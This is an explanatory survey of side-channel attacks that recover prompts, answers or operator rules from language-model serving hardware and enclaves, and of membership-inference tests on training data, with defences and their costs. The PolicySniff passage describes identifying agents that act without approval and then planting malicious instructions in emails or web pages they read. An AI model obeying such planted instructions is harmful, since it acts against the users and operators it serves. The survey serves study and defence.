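That work starts from a complete record of the choices, which a real attacker would find hard to obtain. It suggests power draw and electromagnetic emissions as possible sources. If a provider spreads the experts over several machines, an attacker might only need to see which GPU is active. *MoEcho* (2025) used an Nvidia A6000's performance counters to measure each expert's load and its TLB to recover most of the order in which the experts ran. On an Intel processor, *GATEBLEED* (2025) identified the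 chosen expert every time when the test model's two experts differed in depth by at least eight layers. A typical commercial model chooses among many experts of equal size.

Routing can also reveal the operator's instructions. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to infer whether an agent's system prompt required it to ask for approval before consequential actions such as deleting files. The attacker's program shared a GPU with the agent and timed only its own work. The attacker knew both candidate rules and the agent's task, and had recorded the same task under each rule beforehand.

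In the main test, the attack identified the rule with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still 89% accurate on tasks where both rules lead to the same decision, so an operator can't prevent the leak by hiding what the agent does. An attacker could use the result to find agents that act without asking, then plant malicious instructions in an email or web page that such an agent will read.

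The measurement was conspicuous, however, raising the agent's median processing time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. No third program was using the same part of the GPU, and the serving software ran each selected expert separately. Some faster serving software combines the experts into a fixed sequence of operations, which should leave a weaker trace.

### Lookups in a processor's cache

A language model outputs its answer as token numbers. A program called the detokenizer converts them to text, usually with a lookup table on the CPU, even if the model runs on a GPU. *Detokenization Leaks* describes an attacker's program that runs on the same CPU core and observes which parts of the core's cache each lookup uses. Many tokens use the same parts, so the attacker uses a language model trained on such traces to infer which sentence fits the whole sequence.

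The attacker needs a processor whose cores each run two programs at once, which is the default on most consumer machines. The attacker's program can be an ordinary application or a code editor plugin. Using 250 specially written questions, which took about six minutes, the attacker could learn enough about the table to come close to the attack's best results.

In controlled tests, a second language model rated 57% to 93% of the reconstructed conversational answers as equivalent to the originals. The rating was lenient enough to match a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi with one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, apparently because both went on to mention fatigue and sleep problems. In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the attack recovered the opening of 30% of answers by the same standard, compared with 62% in controlled tests.

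This attack mainly threatens people who run a model on their own computer for privacy and then install an untrustworthy program. Turning off the feature that lets two programs share a core stops the attack but reduces the processor's performance by 25% to 35%. A developer could also shuffle the lookup table from time to time, which would force the attacker to profile it again.

### Does partitioning a GPU prevent the leak?

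Nvidia's larger data-centre GPUs have a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a chip into partitions with their own computing units and memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists the resources reserved for each partition, including L2 cache banks, memory controllers and memory buses. This separation should stop SparLeak from observing another tenant's L2 cache activity, which it needs to classify questions.

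The same survey reports that Nvidia's partitions still shared the last level of the TLB, which two cooperating programs could use to pass messages between partitions. SparLeak reconstructs answers from the TLB, but Chen and colleagues tested it on an unpartitioned chip, so it remains open whether the shared TLB would also expose answers across partitions.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found another gap in Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, and 256 counters track these reads. When a counter reaches its limit, normally 256 reads, the driver (the software that manages the GPU) automatically moves the page into the GPU's own memory.

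All partitions use the same counters and, in the set-up the researchers studied, the same driver. An attacker in one partition can repeatedly trigger moves of their own pages and time them. The moves take longer when a neighbour keeps the driver busy, for instance by starting a program or reserving memory.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify, with 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. The accuracy was 72% when they trained the classifier on one cloud's machine and tested it on another's. They could also estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. This information is far coarser than SparLeak's. An attacker can learn which model a neighbour is running and whether the latest exchange with it was short or long, but not what the exchange was about.

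Even the token count depended on an unusual setup. The test used 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, with one request at a time. The attacker timed the victim's program from startup to shutdown. A commercial server loads its model once and then answers requests for days, so its startup and shutdown don't mark the beginning and end of each answer.

Nvidia told the researchers that it didn't consider the leak a security issue. It argued that the information is coarse and that mutually distrustful tenants don't share NVLink, the fast connection involved. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require the tenants to share that connection. The leak is coarse at present, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect that an attacker could use the counters to estimate, to within about 5%, how often a neighbour reads a particular region of memory.

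Other attacks have crossed partitions by different routes. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Behind Bars that can distinguish between prompts of equal length to a mixture-of-experts model. In their own experiment, Fu, Liu and colleagues tried to infer a user's age from the whole GPU's power consumption while the user's model ran in a partition. That model compresses earlier conversation into a fixed-size memory, which influences its later choice of experts.

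The attacker's age estimates were off by 9.64 years on average, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age. The attack worked only if the attacker could add requests to the user's stored conversation, which hardly any service would permit. After an earlier attack of this kind, Nvidia advised operators to switch off power and temperature readings on partitioned GPUs.

### Enclaves

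Partitions protect tenants from each other but not from the company that runs the machine. A cloud provider normally controls the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and can use it to read a model's parameters and a user's prompt. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the server has to decrypt the prompt before processing it.

An enclave also protects data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts the contents only inside the chip, so the operator sees ciphertext. Intel's SGX does this for selected parts of a program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do it for a whole virtual machine, so a customer can move an existing service into an enclave without rewriting it. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with the H100, which blocks outside access to the GPU memory that holds the parameters and the KV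 cache. Data traveling between the processor and the GPU is encrypted.

#### Checking an enclave from a distance

A user can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether it runs in an enclave. Remote attestation solves this problem, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
2. It signs a report with this fingerprint and the version of its own firmware, using a key that leads back to the manufacturer.
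3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. Only if both are right does it send the prompt, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.

The check is only as useful as the user's knowledge of the expected software. A valid report for a program that nobody outside the company has inspected proves that this program is running, not that it keeps prompts secret. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) that an enclave around the model doesn't automatically cover an AI agent's memory store, its tools or the other agents it talks to. If an agent sends a search query to an outside service, the enclave no longer protects the query.

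#### Costs and providers

Enclaves can run language models with little slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for the company Confidential.ai, reported losses on the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They put the loss at 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but at 30% to 40% with common serving programs on their default settings.

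Enclaves add delay because data must be encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. The GPU's own calculations are no slower. Part of the delay is fixed per operation, so it matters less when a server handles many requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, where overhead was high for short inputs and small batches but shrank as inputs and batches grew. Methods that compute directly on encrypted data need no trusted hardware, but they are 100 to 10,000 times slower than normal processing, according to Forough and colleagues.

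Customers who want to run a model in an enclave can already rent the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents virtual machines that combine Intel TDX with an H100. Microsoft documents a similar offer called Confidential AI. Anthropic has published design principles for confidential inference, but these are not a service that customers can use. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT managers by the market researcher IDC, 18% said their organisation was using enclaves in production and 57% said it was testing them. These figures cover all kinds of computing, not just AI.

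### Recovering text from inside an enclave

Encryption hides the contents of an enclave's memory but not which pages the enclave uses. The operator's software manages those pages and can temporarily block one to detect whether the enclave tries to access it. *SparSEEty* uses this technique to recover prompts and answers from a model in an Intel TDX enclave. The attacker is the operator, or someone who has taken over the operator's software, and doesn't need an account with the service.

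The model in this attack runs on ordinary processors with PowerInfer, a serving program that skips neurons (a model's small computing units) that are inactive for the current token. Each neuron's weights take up 6 or 8 KiB, more than a 4 KiB page, so an attacker who sees the enclave read a page knows which neuron was active.

The attacker could reconstruct the text by monitoring 100 well-chosen neurons in the model's first layer, which has between 11,008 and 24,576. For each token, the attacker runs a copy of the same model to rank the likely next words, then takes the highest-ranked word that would activate the neurons observed. The reconstructed text almost always matched the original, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of overlapping word sequences. With only 40 neurons, the attack got some details wrong, such as "19 April 2001" for "19 April 1984". Monitoring 100 neurons slowed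 the model by at most 7.2%.

This attack recovers text much more completely than SparLeak, since it can find any word in the model's vocabulary, but it works under narrower conditions. The researchers tested five older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of these don't naturally have many inactive neurons, so the researchers modified PowerInfer to skip the weakest half. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, although private fine-tuning didn't protect the text. The attack doesn't apply to a model that runs entirely on a GPU. When the GPU handled the busier half of the neurons and the processor handled the rest, the attack still recovered the text perfectly for three of the five models but failed almost completely for one.

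An operator who turns off the skipping removes this leak but may lose up to half the speed. Other leaks would remain. *SparSEEty* cites TDXRay, an attack that recovers prompts from a TDX enclave by following the tokenizer's lookups. TDXRay doesn't depend on skipped work, so to stop it a developer would have to rewrite the tokenizer to read the same memory for every word.

TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues presented in 2025, requires physical access to the server. The attacker places a probe between the processor and its memory modules and records the encrypted traffic. The researchers extracted keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass the remote check, and users will send their prompts to it. Data centre staff or a government that seizes a server could do this, but another tenant or a remote hacker couldn't.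 An enclave is supposed to keep out staff and governments too, but Intel's security promises for TDX exclude attackers with physical access, so customers still have to trust whoever controls access to the hardware.

### How often strangers share a GPU

SparLeak and PAGE404 both assume that an attacker can run a program on the victim's GPU, and neither measures how often strangers share one. Nazaraliyev and colleagues argue that the high price of machines such as the GH200 encourages sharing. They also cite earlier research in which attackers placed their programs alongside a chosen victim's in a public cloud.

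There are good reasons to doubt that an attacker could run a program on the same GPUs as a large model. The model's parameters are spread over several GPUs, and the KV cache needs much of the remaining memory, so a provider gains nothing by letting a stranger's program compete for that space. Customers of a large chatbot service may have their conversations processed on the same GPU as those of thousands of strangers, but they can only send prompts, so none of them can run the code needed to time the GPU's hardware cache.

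Small models leave plenty of room on a GPU for other tenants. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB of the 48 GB on the GPU that Chen and colleagues used. Companies and universities often divide GPUs among departments or research groups, whose members know who the others are. Strangers are most likely to share a GPU when they rent parts of it from a cloud company. A customer who runs a model this way should ask whether the provider partitions the GPU or only switches between programs.

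### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it blocks | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated GPU | Other tenants' view of the GPU's cache and TLB | Traces in the rest of the machine; everything the operator can see | Idle capacity |
| Partitioning | Most direct contention between tenants | Activity in shared drivers, counters and tables; total power | Less flexible use of the chip |
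| Enclave | The operator's access to memory contents | Memory-access patterns; physical probing | 1% to 8% of throughput if well configured |
| Input-independent computation | Traces of skipped work and lookups | Length of the text; power consumption | The time that skipping would have saved |

A dedicated GPU is the best protection against other tenants, and anyone who serves a large model needs whole GPUs anyway. Renting the whole machine is safer still. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between separate GPUs that use the same computer's memory. PAGE404 also identified a neighbour's programs when they ran only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy on 25 standard tests.

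Partitioning is a reasonable compromise for a small model whose prompts are not especially sensitive. Attacks across partitions have so far mostly identified the model or the length of an exchange. A hospital or law firm should not rely on partitioning, because researchers keep finding components that the partitions still share.

Enclaves complement dedicated hardware but don't replace it, because they address a different threat. They are worth their modest overhead for customers who don't want to trust the cloud provider's software and staff. The choice of serving program also matters for these customers, because an operator can observe memory accesses much better than another tenant can.

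Making computation independent of the input removes the cause of most of these leaks, but it is more practical for some services than for others. A short-prompt service that uses ordinary attention loses nothing by leaving sparse attention off. A mixture-of-experts model would have to run every expert for every token, losing the computation it saves by running only some of them. Power consumption can also still leak data, because changing the numbers in a calculation changes the power it uses. Fu, Liu and colleagues ran one step of a model on a test board with a fixed schedule, so that the sequence of operations never depended on the data. From power measurements, they correctly inferred a private detail with four possible values for 51 of 64 invented people. The attacker needs measuring equipment at the device and many repetitions.

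An operator can sometimes keep the secret out of the model's computation. In *PolicySniff*, Fu and colleagues moved the approval rule from the agent's prompt to a separate program that checks each action after the model proposes it. The agent made the same decisions as before, and the attacker's timing classifier no longer worked.

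## Was a text in the pretraining data?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text, perhaps years earlier, whereas side channels expose text that the model is processing or has just processed. Publishers hope to use membership tests as evidence that a company trained on their articles, and researchers use them to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

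Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to machine learning. They attacked classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharge records. Membership is harder to infer for pretraining data, because a language model may train on trillions of tokens and process a given text only once.

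### Why a simple loss test fails

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) applies the membership game to a single text, x. After collecting x, but before training, the developer flips a coin and removes x if the coin lands tails. The attacker must guess how the coin landed.

The obvious clue is the model's loss on x, which measures how badly the model predicts it. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the actual next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p over all positions. The loss is 0.69 if every token gets a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if every token gets 10%. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the training text, so a model trained on x usually has a slightly lower loss on it than it would otherwise have had.

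The attacker doesn't know what a text's loss would have been if the model hadn't been trained on it, and some texts are far more predictable than others. An attacker who flags everything below a fixed loss will flag a standard cookie notice even if that copy wasn't in the training data, because the model was trained on thousands like it. The same attacker can miss a poem in dialect that was in the training data, because its loss can still be high. In the image experiment by Carlini and colleagues, a high loss was a far better sign of non-membership than a low loss was of membership. The 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members.

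Several attacks are designed to correct for predictability using only the target model. The zlib test compares the loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression, since repetitive text compresses well. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%, on the assumption that an unseen text contains more very unlikely tokens. Min-K%++ also accounts for the probabilities the model gave to alternative tokens at each position.

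### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates what the loss on x would be in both versions of the game. It starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. At any fixed false-positive rate, the best way to choose between two hypotheses is to compare how probable each makes the observation:

Λ = p(model | x in the training data) / p(model | x left out)

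Nobody can compute these probabilities for all of a model's parameters, so LiRA replaces the model with a single number, its loss on x. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, some with x and some without.
2. The attacker measures each reference model's loss on x.
3. A normal distribution is a reasonable approximation for each group of losses, so the attacker needs only the mean and standard deviation of each.
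4. The attacker measures the target model's loss on x, divides its probability density under the "with" distribution by that under the "without" distribution, and flags x if the ratio is high enough.

Suppose the reference models trained with x have an average loss of 2.0 on it, those trained without it have an average of 2.6, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups. The target model's loss is 2.1. That is 0.2 standard deviations from the first mean and 1 from the second, which gives

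Λ = exp(−0.2² / 2) / exp(−1² / 2) = 0.980 / 0.607 ≈ 1.6

The observed loss is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if x was in the training data. For an attacker who thought the odds were even, the probability of membership rises from 50% to 62%. If only one candidate text in 1,000 is a member, it rises from 0.1% to 0.16%.

To keep the false-positive rate for x at 1%, the attacker would have to set the loss threshold at about 1.44. Only 13% of models trained with x would have a loss below that threshold, even though the AUC in this example is 0.80.

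LiRA correctly avoids flagging the cookie notice. The reference models have nearly the same low loss on it whether or not they were trained on that copy, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

On an image classifier, LiRA found about ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that such results overstate the threat. LiRA's advantage shrank substantially when developers used standard methods to limit overfitting, and its precision dropped when members were rare among the candidates. Its scores still ranked records by risk fairly well, which is useful for a developer's own audit.

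### LiRA on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train all the reference models. So for years researchers ran strong attacks on small models and weak attacks on large ones, and couldn't tell whether the poor results on language models came from the attacks or from the models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes et al., 2025) addressed this by using 128 reference models per attack, 64 trained with each text and 64 without it. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on C4, a public collection of web text.

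When each model was trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the attack's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The AUC rose with repeated passes over the same text, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters. With the training set fixed at about 8.3 million texts, the attack correctly identified more training texts in larger models at every false-positive rate tested.

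Whether the attack flagged a particular text depended heavily on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts, and attacked every version with the same reference models. The AUC stayed close to 0.752, but at a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions on 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with each text flagged in about half the versions. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were on such texts.

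Hayes and colleagues conclude that even a correct flag on such a text is not reliable evidence of membership, because shuffling the same data differently could have removed the flag. That seems slightly too strong, since only 0.03% of non-members behaved this way at the 2% rate. An attacker has only one version of the model to examine, so the main effect for them is that they miss many members by chance.

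### Test sets that a calendar could solve

Many earlier papers reported much better results. On WikiMIA, a popular test set, Min-K%++ reached an AUC of 0.84. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A page that mentions the 2023 Chinese balloon over North America can't have been in the training data of a model from 2022, so anyone can identify it as a non-member without querying the model.

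Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how far one can get without the model. They built simple classifiers that looked only at the text, for example at its dates or vocabulary, and compared them with the best published attacks on eight test sets. The classifiers won on all eight. Five of the results were:

| Test set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Text-only classifier |
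|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2023 | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books a model had memorised and books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Research papers from before March 2023 and from that month | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
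| arXiv, one month against the next | Papers from February and March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions and captions translated into English | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

In the larger arXiv test, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was in the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and they had no false positives. Dates were still detectable when the gap was only one month. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than the earlier papers to contain the term "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a conference with a deadline that month.

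The BookMIA result is weaker than it looks in the table, because the classifier had partly learned to recognise authors and their characters. When Das and colleagues put each author's books in either the training data or the test data, but not both, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, below that of the published attack. But 0.803 is still far above the 0.5 expected on a fair test set.

An attack that does well on such a test set may be detecting membership or only differences in date and topic, and the score can't show which. A fair test needs a model whose training data is known.

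### Results on larger and newer models

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models, which makes such tests possible. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (*OLMo-Detect*, October 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took members and non-members from the same sources and matched them on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They rejected non-members that shared many word sequences with the training data. A text-only classifier then scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

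The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them was the zlib test, among the simplest of the 18. Its AUC varied with the size of the model and with the training stage:

| Parameters | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 13 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

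Mid-training is a shorter stage that uses selected, higher-quality text, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions. The overall average overstates how easy pretraining data was to detect. Shi and colleagues attribute the high mid-training scores to the type of data, especially curated maths problems, rather than to the stage itself. They also report that scores stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion parameters, except for a slight gain with the zlib test. Results on OLMo 3 and two other model families were similar.

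Matching the vocabulary doesn't guarantee that members and non-members are equally predictable, so part of what remains may still reflect predictability. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, addressed this by running the membership game inside a real training run. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real texts, with similar length, source and difficulty. They then repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

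For 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted once, training on a document made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average, and in 85% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. Individual documents were still hard to identify. With the twin as a reference model, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that rate would be non-members.

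A version of the score that allowed for random variation within each document raised the share caught to 8.8%. Separate thresholds for each kind of document raised it further, to 31.4%. These figures are close to a best case, since no outsider would have the twin:

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 |
| An official run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| The published model from before mid-training | 0.603 |
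| None | 0.517 to 0.566 |

The trace also survived the full official post-training. Afterward, 89% of the average effect remained, and the AUC with a matching twin was still 0.697. An attacker can therefore test the finished chat model if its parameters are public or the service reports token probabilities.

The experiment covers one small model, and every inserted document started at the beginning of a training window, which probably made detection easier.

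### Repeated and unusual texts

An attack with a low average success rate can still detect a text that appears many times in the training data. Banaei and colleagues inserted some research papers up to 32 times, and the effect on the loss grew in proportion to the number of copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack caught 6% of the papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

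Memorisation also depends on the size of the training collection. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted biographies, book passages and other texts up to 256 times. The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, so a password that appears once is safer in a larger collection. Commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens, which should protect text that appears once, but they are also much larger, which weakens this protection.

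Text used early in training can become harder to detect as training continues. Wei and colleagues found that models forget sensitive text if it isn't repeated, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to detect. In Banaei and colleagues' training run, however, the order of the documents made almost no difference by the end. Early documents lost at least 79% of their initial effect, but that effect had been larger than later documents' because the model changed more per step at the start. The protection a text gets from coming early therefore depends on how the developer schedules training.

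It is less clear which texts are exposed when a model trains on them only once. Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts and texts with rarer words were more vulnerable, but Banaei and colleagues got their best results on short, often formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With a separate threshold for such posts, the basic attack detected 52% of them, compared with 5.5% of research papers. The average effect was similar for both, but the papers' scores varied much more, which made the effect harder to detect.

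For a private person, the number of copies online is probably the best guide to whether a membership test can detect a text. A home address on one obscure web page is hard to detect, whereas a leaked letter that dozens of sites reposted may be easy. Membership tests also don't measure the risk that a model will recite a text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack detected a text and how easily they could get the model to recite it.

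*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models are considerably more exposed than pretrained ones because companies train them on small datasets, often in several passes. Differential privacy can limit the success of any membership test on either kind of model, even for unusual records.

### Can a membership test prove that a company used a text?

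An author who accuses a company of training on a book has to show that the test used as evidence has a low false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a commercial model. The relevant rate is how often the test would still flag the book if the company trained the model many times without it. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

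Claimants can instead measure how often the test flags other texts that the model can't have seen, but this rate can differ from the probability of wrongly flagging the book. Suppose that a model trained without the book would, by chance, have a low loss on it in half of all training runs, but would always have a high loss on every other unseen text. A test that flags texts with low loss would then have a measured false-positive rate of zero, although its true rate for the book would be 50%.

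Using texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date reduces the differences between the two groups, but the earlier texts may not be in the training data either. If the company collected its research papers a year before the cutoff, the papers in both groups are non-members, and the test cannot detect training on research papers even if the company used thousands of older ones.

Membership inference attacks are most likely to wrongly flag texts that resemble the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag the close neighbours of a real member, and described how a company could use this to discredit an auditor in court. Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect with research papers. Training on other papers lowered the model's loss on papers they had never inserted by more (0.042 on a log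 scale) than inclusion lowered it on the inserted papers (0.023).

AI-written text is another source of error. In *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that existing attacks can give AI-written text higher membership scores than real training text, even when it was written by a model other than the one being tested. Chatbots choose words that language models assign high probability, so any such model rates their output as likely, as it does text it was trained on.

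The definition of a member can also be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data, and that a lightly edited copy of a private text may still contain the sensitive information even though it no longer matches the original.

#### Testing a whole collection

A publisher usually wants to know whether a company used its archive, not one particular article. Testing many documents together averages out the noise that makes single decisions unreliable. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times its standard deviation. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the usual formula gives

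n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

so 13 pairs are enough. With the published earlier model as the reference instead of the twin, the test needs 87 pairs, which is still a small part of a newspaper's archive.

The calculation holds only if the comparison documents match the suspected ones in everything except membership. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that were not in the model's training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated membership in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents doesn't remove this error, because the two kinds of text still differ in the same way.

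Some researchers suggest comparing the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probability it assigns to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as well have called him "Leo Osborne", a model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would assign the published version a far higher probability than the Osborne version. The test would wrongly indicate that the company had used the novels.

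#### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests on canaries, which are unique made-up records that a publisher plants in advance. A news site could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and hide it in the page's code, where only automated programs are likely to read it. It can later compare the model's loss on the hidden number with the loss on other numbers the site could have drawn.

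If the company didn't train on the article, the model has no connection to the real number, which is therefore equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is among the best k of N candidates is then at most k/N. A test that counts a place in the top 10 of 1,000 as a positive result therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, whatever else the company trained on.

A publisher has to plant canaries before the company collects the data, so canaries can't help with books already online. Companies may also strip hidden text, and a number that appears only once has only a weak effect on the model. Combining results from many articles partly makes up for this. Suppose a publisher randomly picks one of two strings for each of 20 articles, and the model later gives the published string the higher probability in 17 cases. Chance alone would produce 17 or more only 0.13% of the time.

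Watermarks spread a similar signal through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the watermarked text uses words from one list slightly more often than normal. A model trained on that text will do the same. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this bias when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. Few publishers supply close to 5% of a pretraining collection, and the method works better for text that a language model writes or rephrases than for an author's own prose.

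Verbatim extraction needs no preparation. If a short prompt gets the model to produce a long, distinctive passage that the prompt doesn't contain, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Claimants in lawsuits against AI companies have typically relied on this kind of evidence. The method works only for text the model can still recite, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the company left the text out of the training data.

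## Was a record used to fine-tune a shared model?

Membership tests that mostly fail on pretraining data can work very well on fine-tuning data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public language model on a few thousand notes from its addiction clinic, then lets all its staff query the model, though most have no right to read the notes. A clerk who has seen one note about a neighbour, perhaps in a misdirected letter, could test whether that note was in the fine-tuning data.

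### Why fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace

Each record has more influence in a small dataset. With 10,000 records, three passes and batches of 16, fine-tuning takes 1,875 updates. Each record appears in three batches and makes up a sixteenth of each, whereas a pretraining batch usually holds thousands of texts. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training weakens its effect.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 news texts and attacked it after each pass over them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 54.1% of the texts after one pass and 90.2% after three. When they increased another model's training set from 10,000 to 250,000 texts, the attack's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.72.

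### The public base model as a reference

LiRA requires the attacker to train many reference models, but fine-tuning usually starts from a public model that anyone can download. This base model has not trained on the private records, so its loss on a record shows how predictable the text was before fine-tuning. The attacker computes

score(x) = ln p(x | fine-tuned model) − ln p(x | base model)

The score for a record of n tokens is n times the fall in average loss from the base model to the fine-tuned model. If a 40-token record has an average loss of 2.9 under the base model and 2.1 under the fine-tuned model, its score is 40 × 0.8 = 32 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the average loss on a similar 40-token record from outside the training data falls by 0.2, its score is 8 nats.

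The non-member scores above zero because the model has learned the style and vocabulary of such notes from other records. The attacker therefore has to set the threshold above the usual score for non-members. A score of 32 nats means that fine-tuning has made the text about 80 trillion (e³²) times as probable, but this ratio is not the odds that the text was in the training data.

The total also grows with record length. A 160-token non-member whose loss falls by 0.2 nats per token also scores 32 nats, so an attacker comparing records of different lengths should use the average per token, which is 0.8 for the member and 0.2 for the non-member.

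### Self-prompt calibration

A better reference model would match the style of the private data without having been trained on the records themselves. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds one from the target model's own output. The attacker gives the fine-tuned model short pieces of public text, collects the continuations, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on them. The attack also compares the record's probability with that of slightly reworded versions, since training raises the probability of the exact wording more.

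Fu and colleagues tested this on four models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a layer with a d × k weight matrix W, the adapter is two thin matrices, A (d × r) and B (r × k), and the layer uses W + AB in place of W. If d and k are 4,096 and r is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for that layer instead of 16.8 million.

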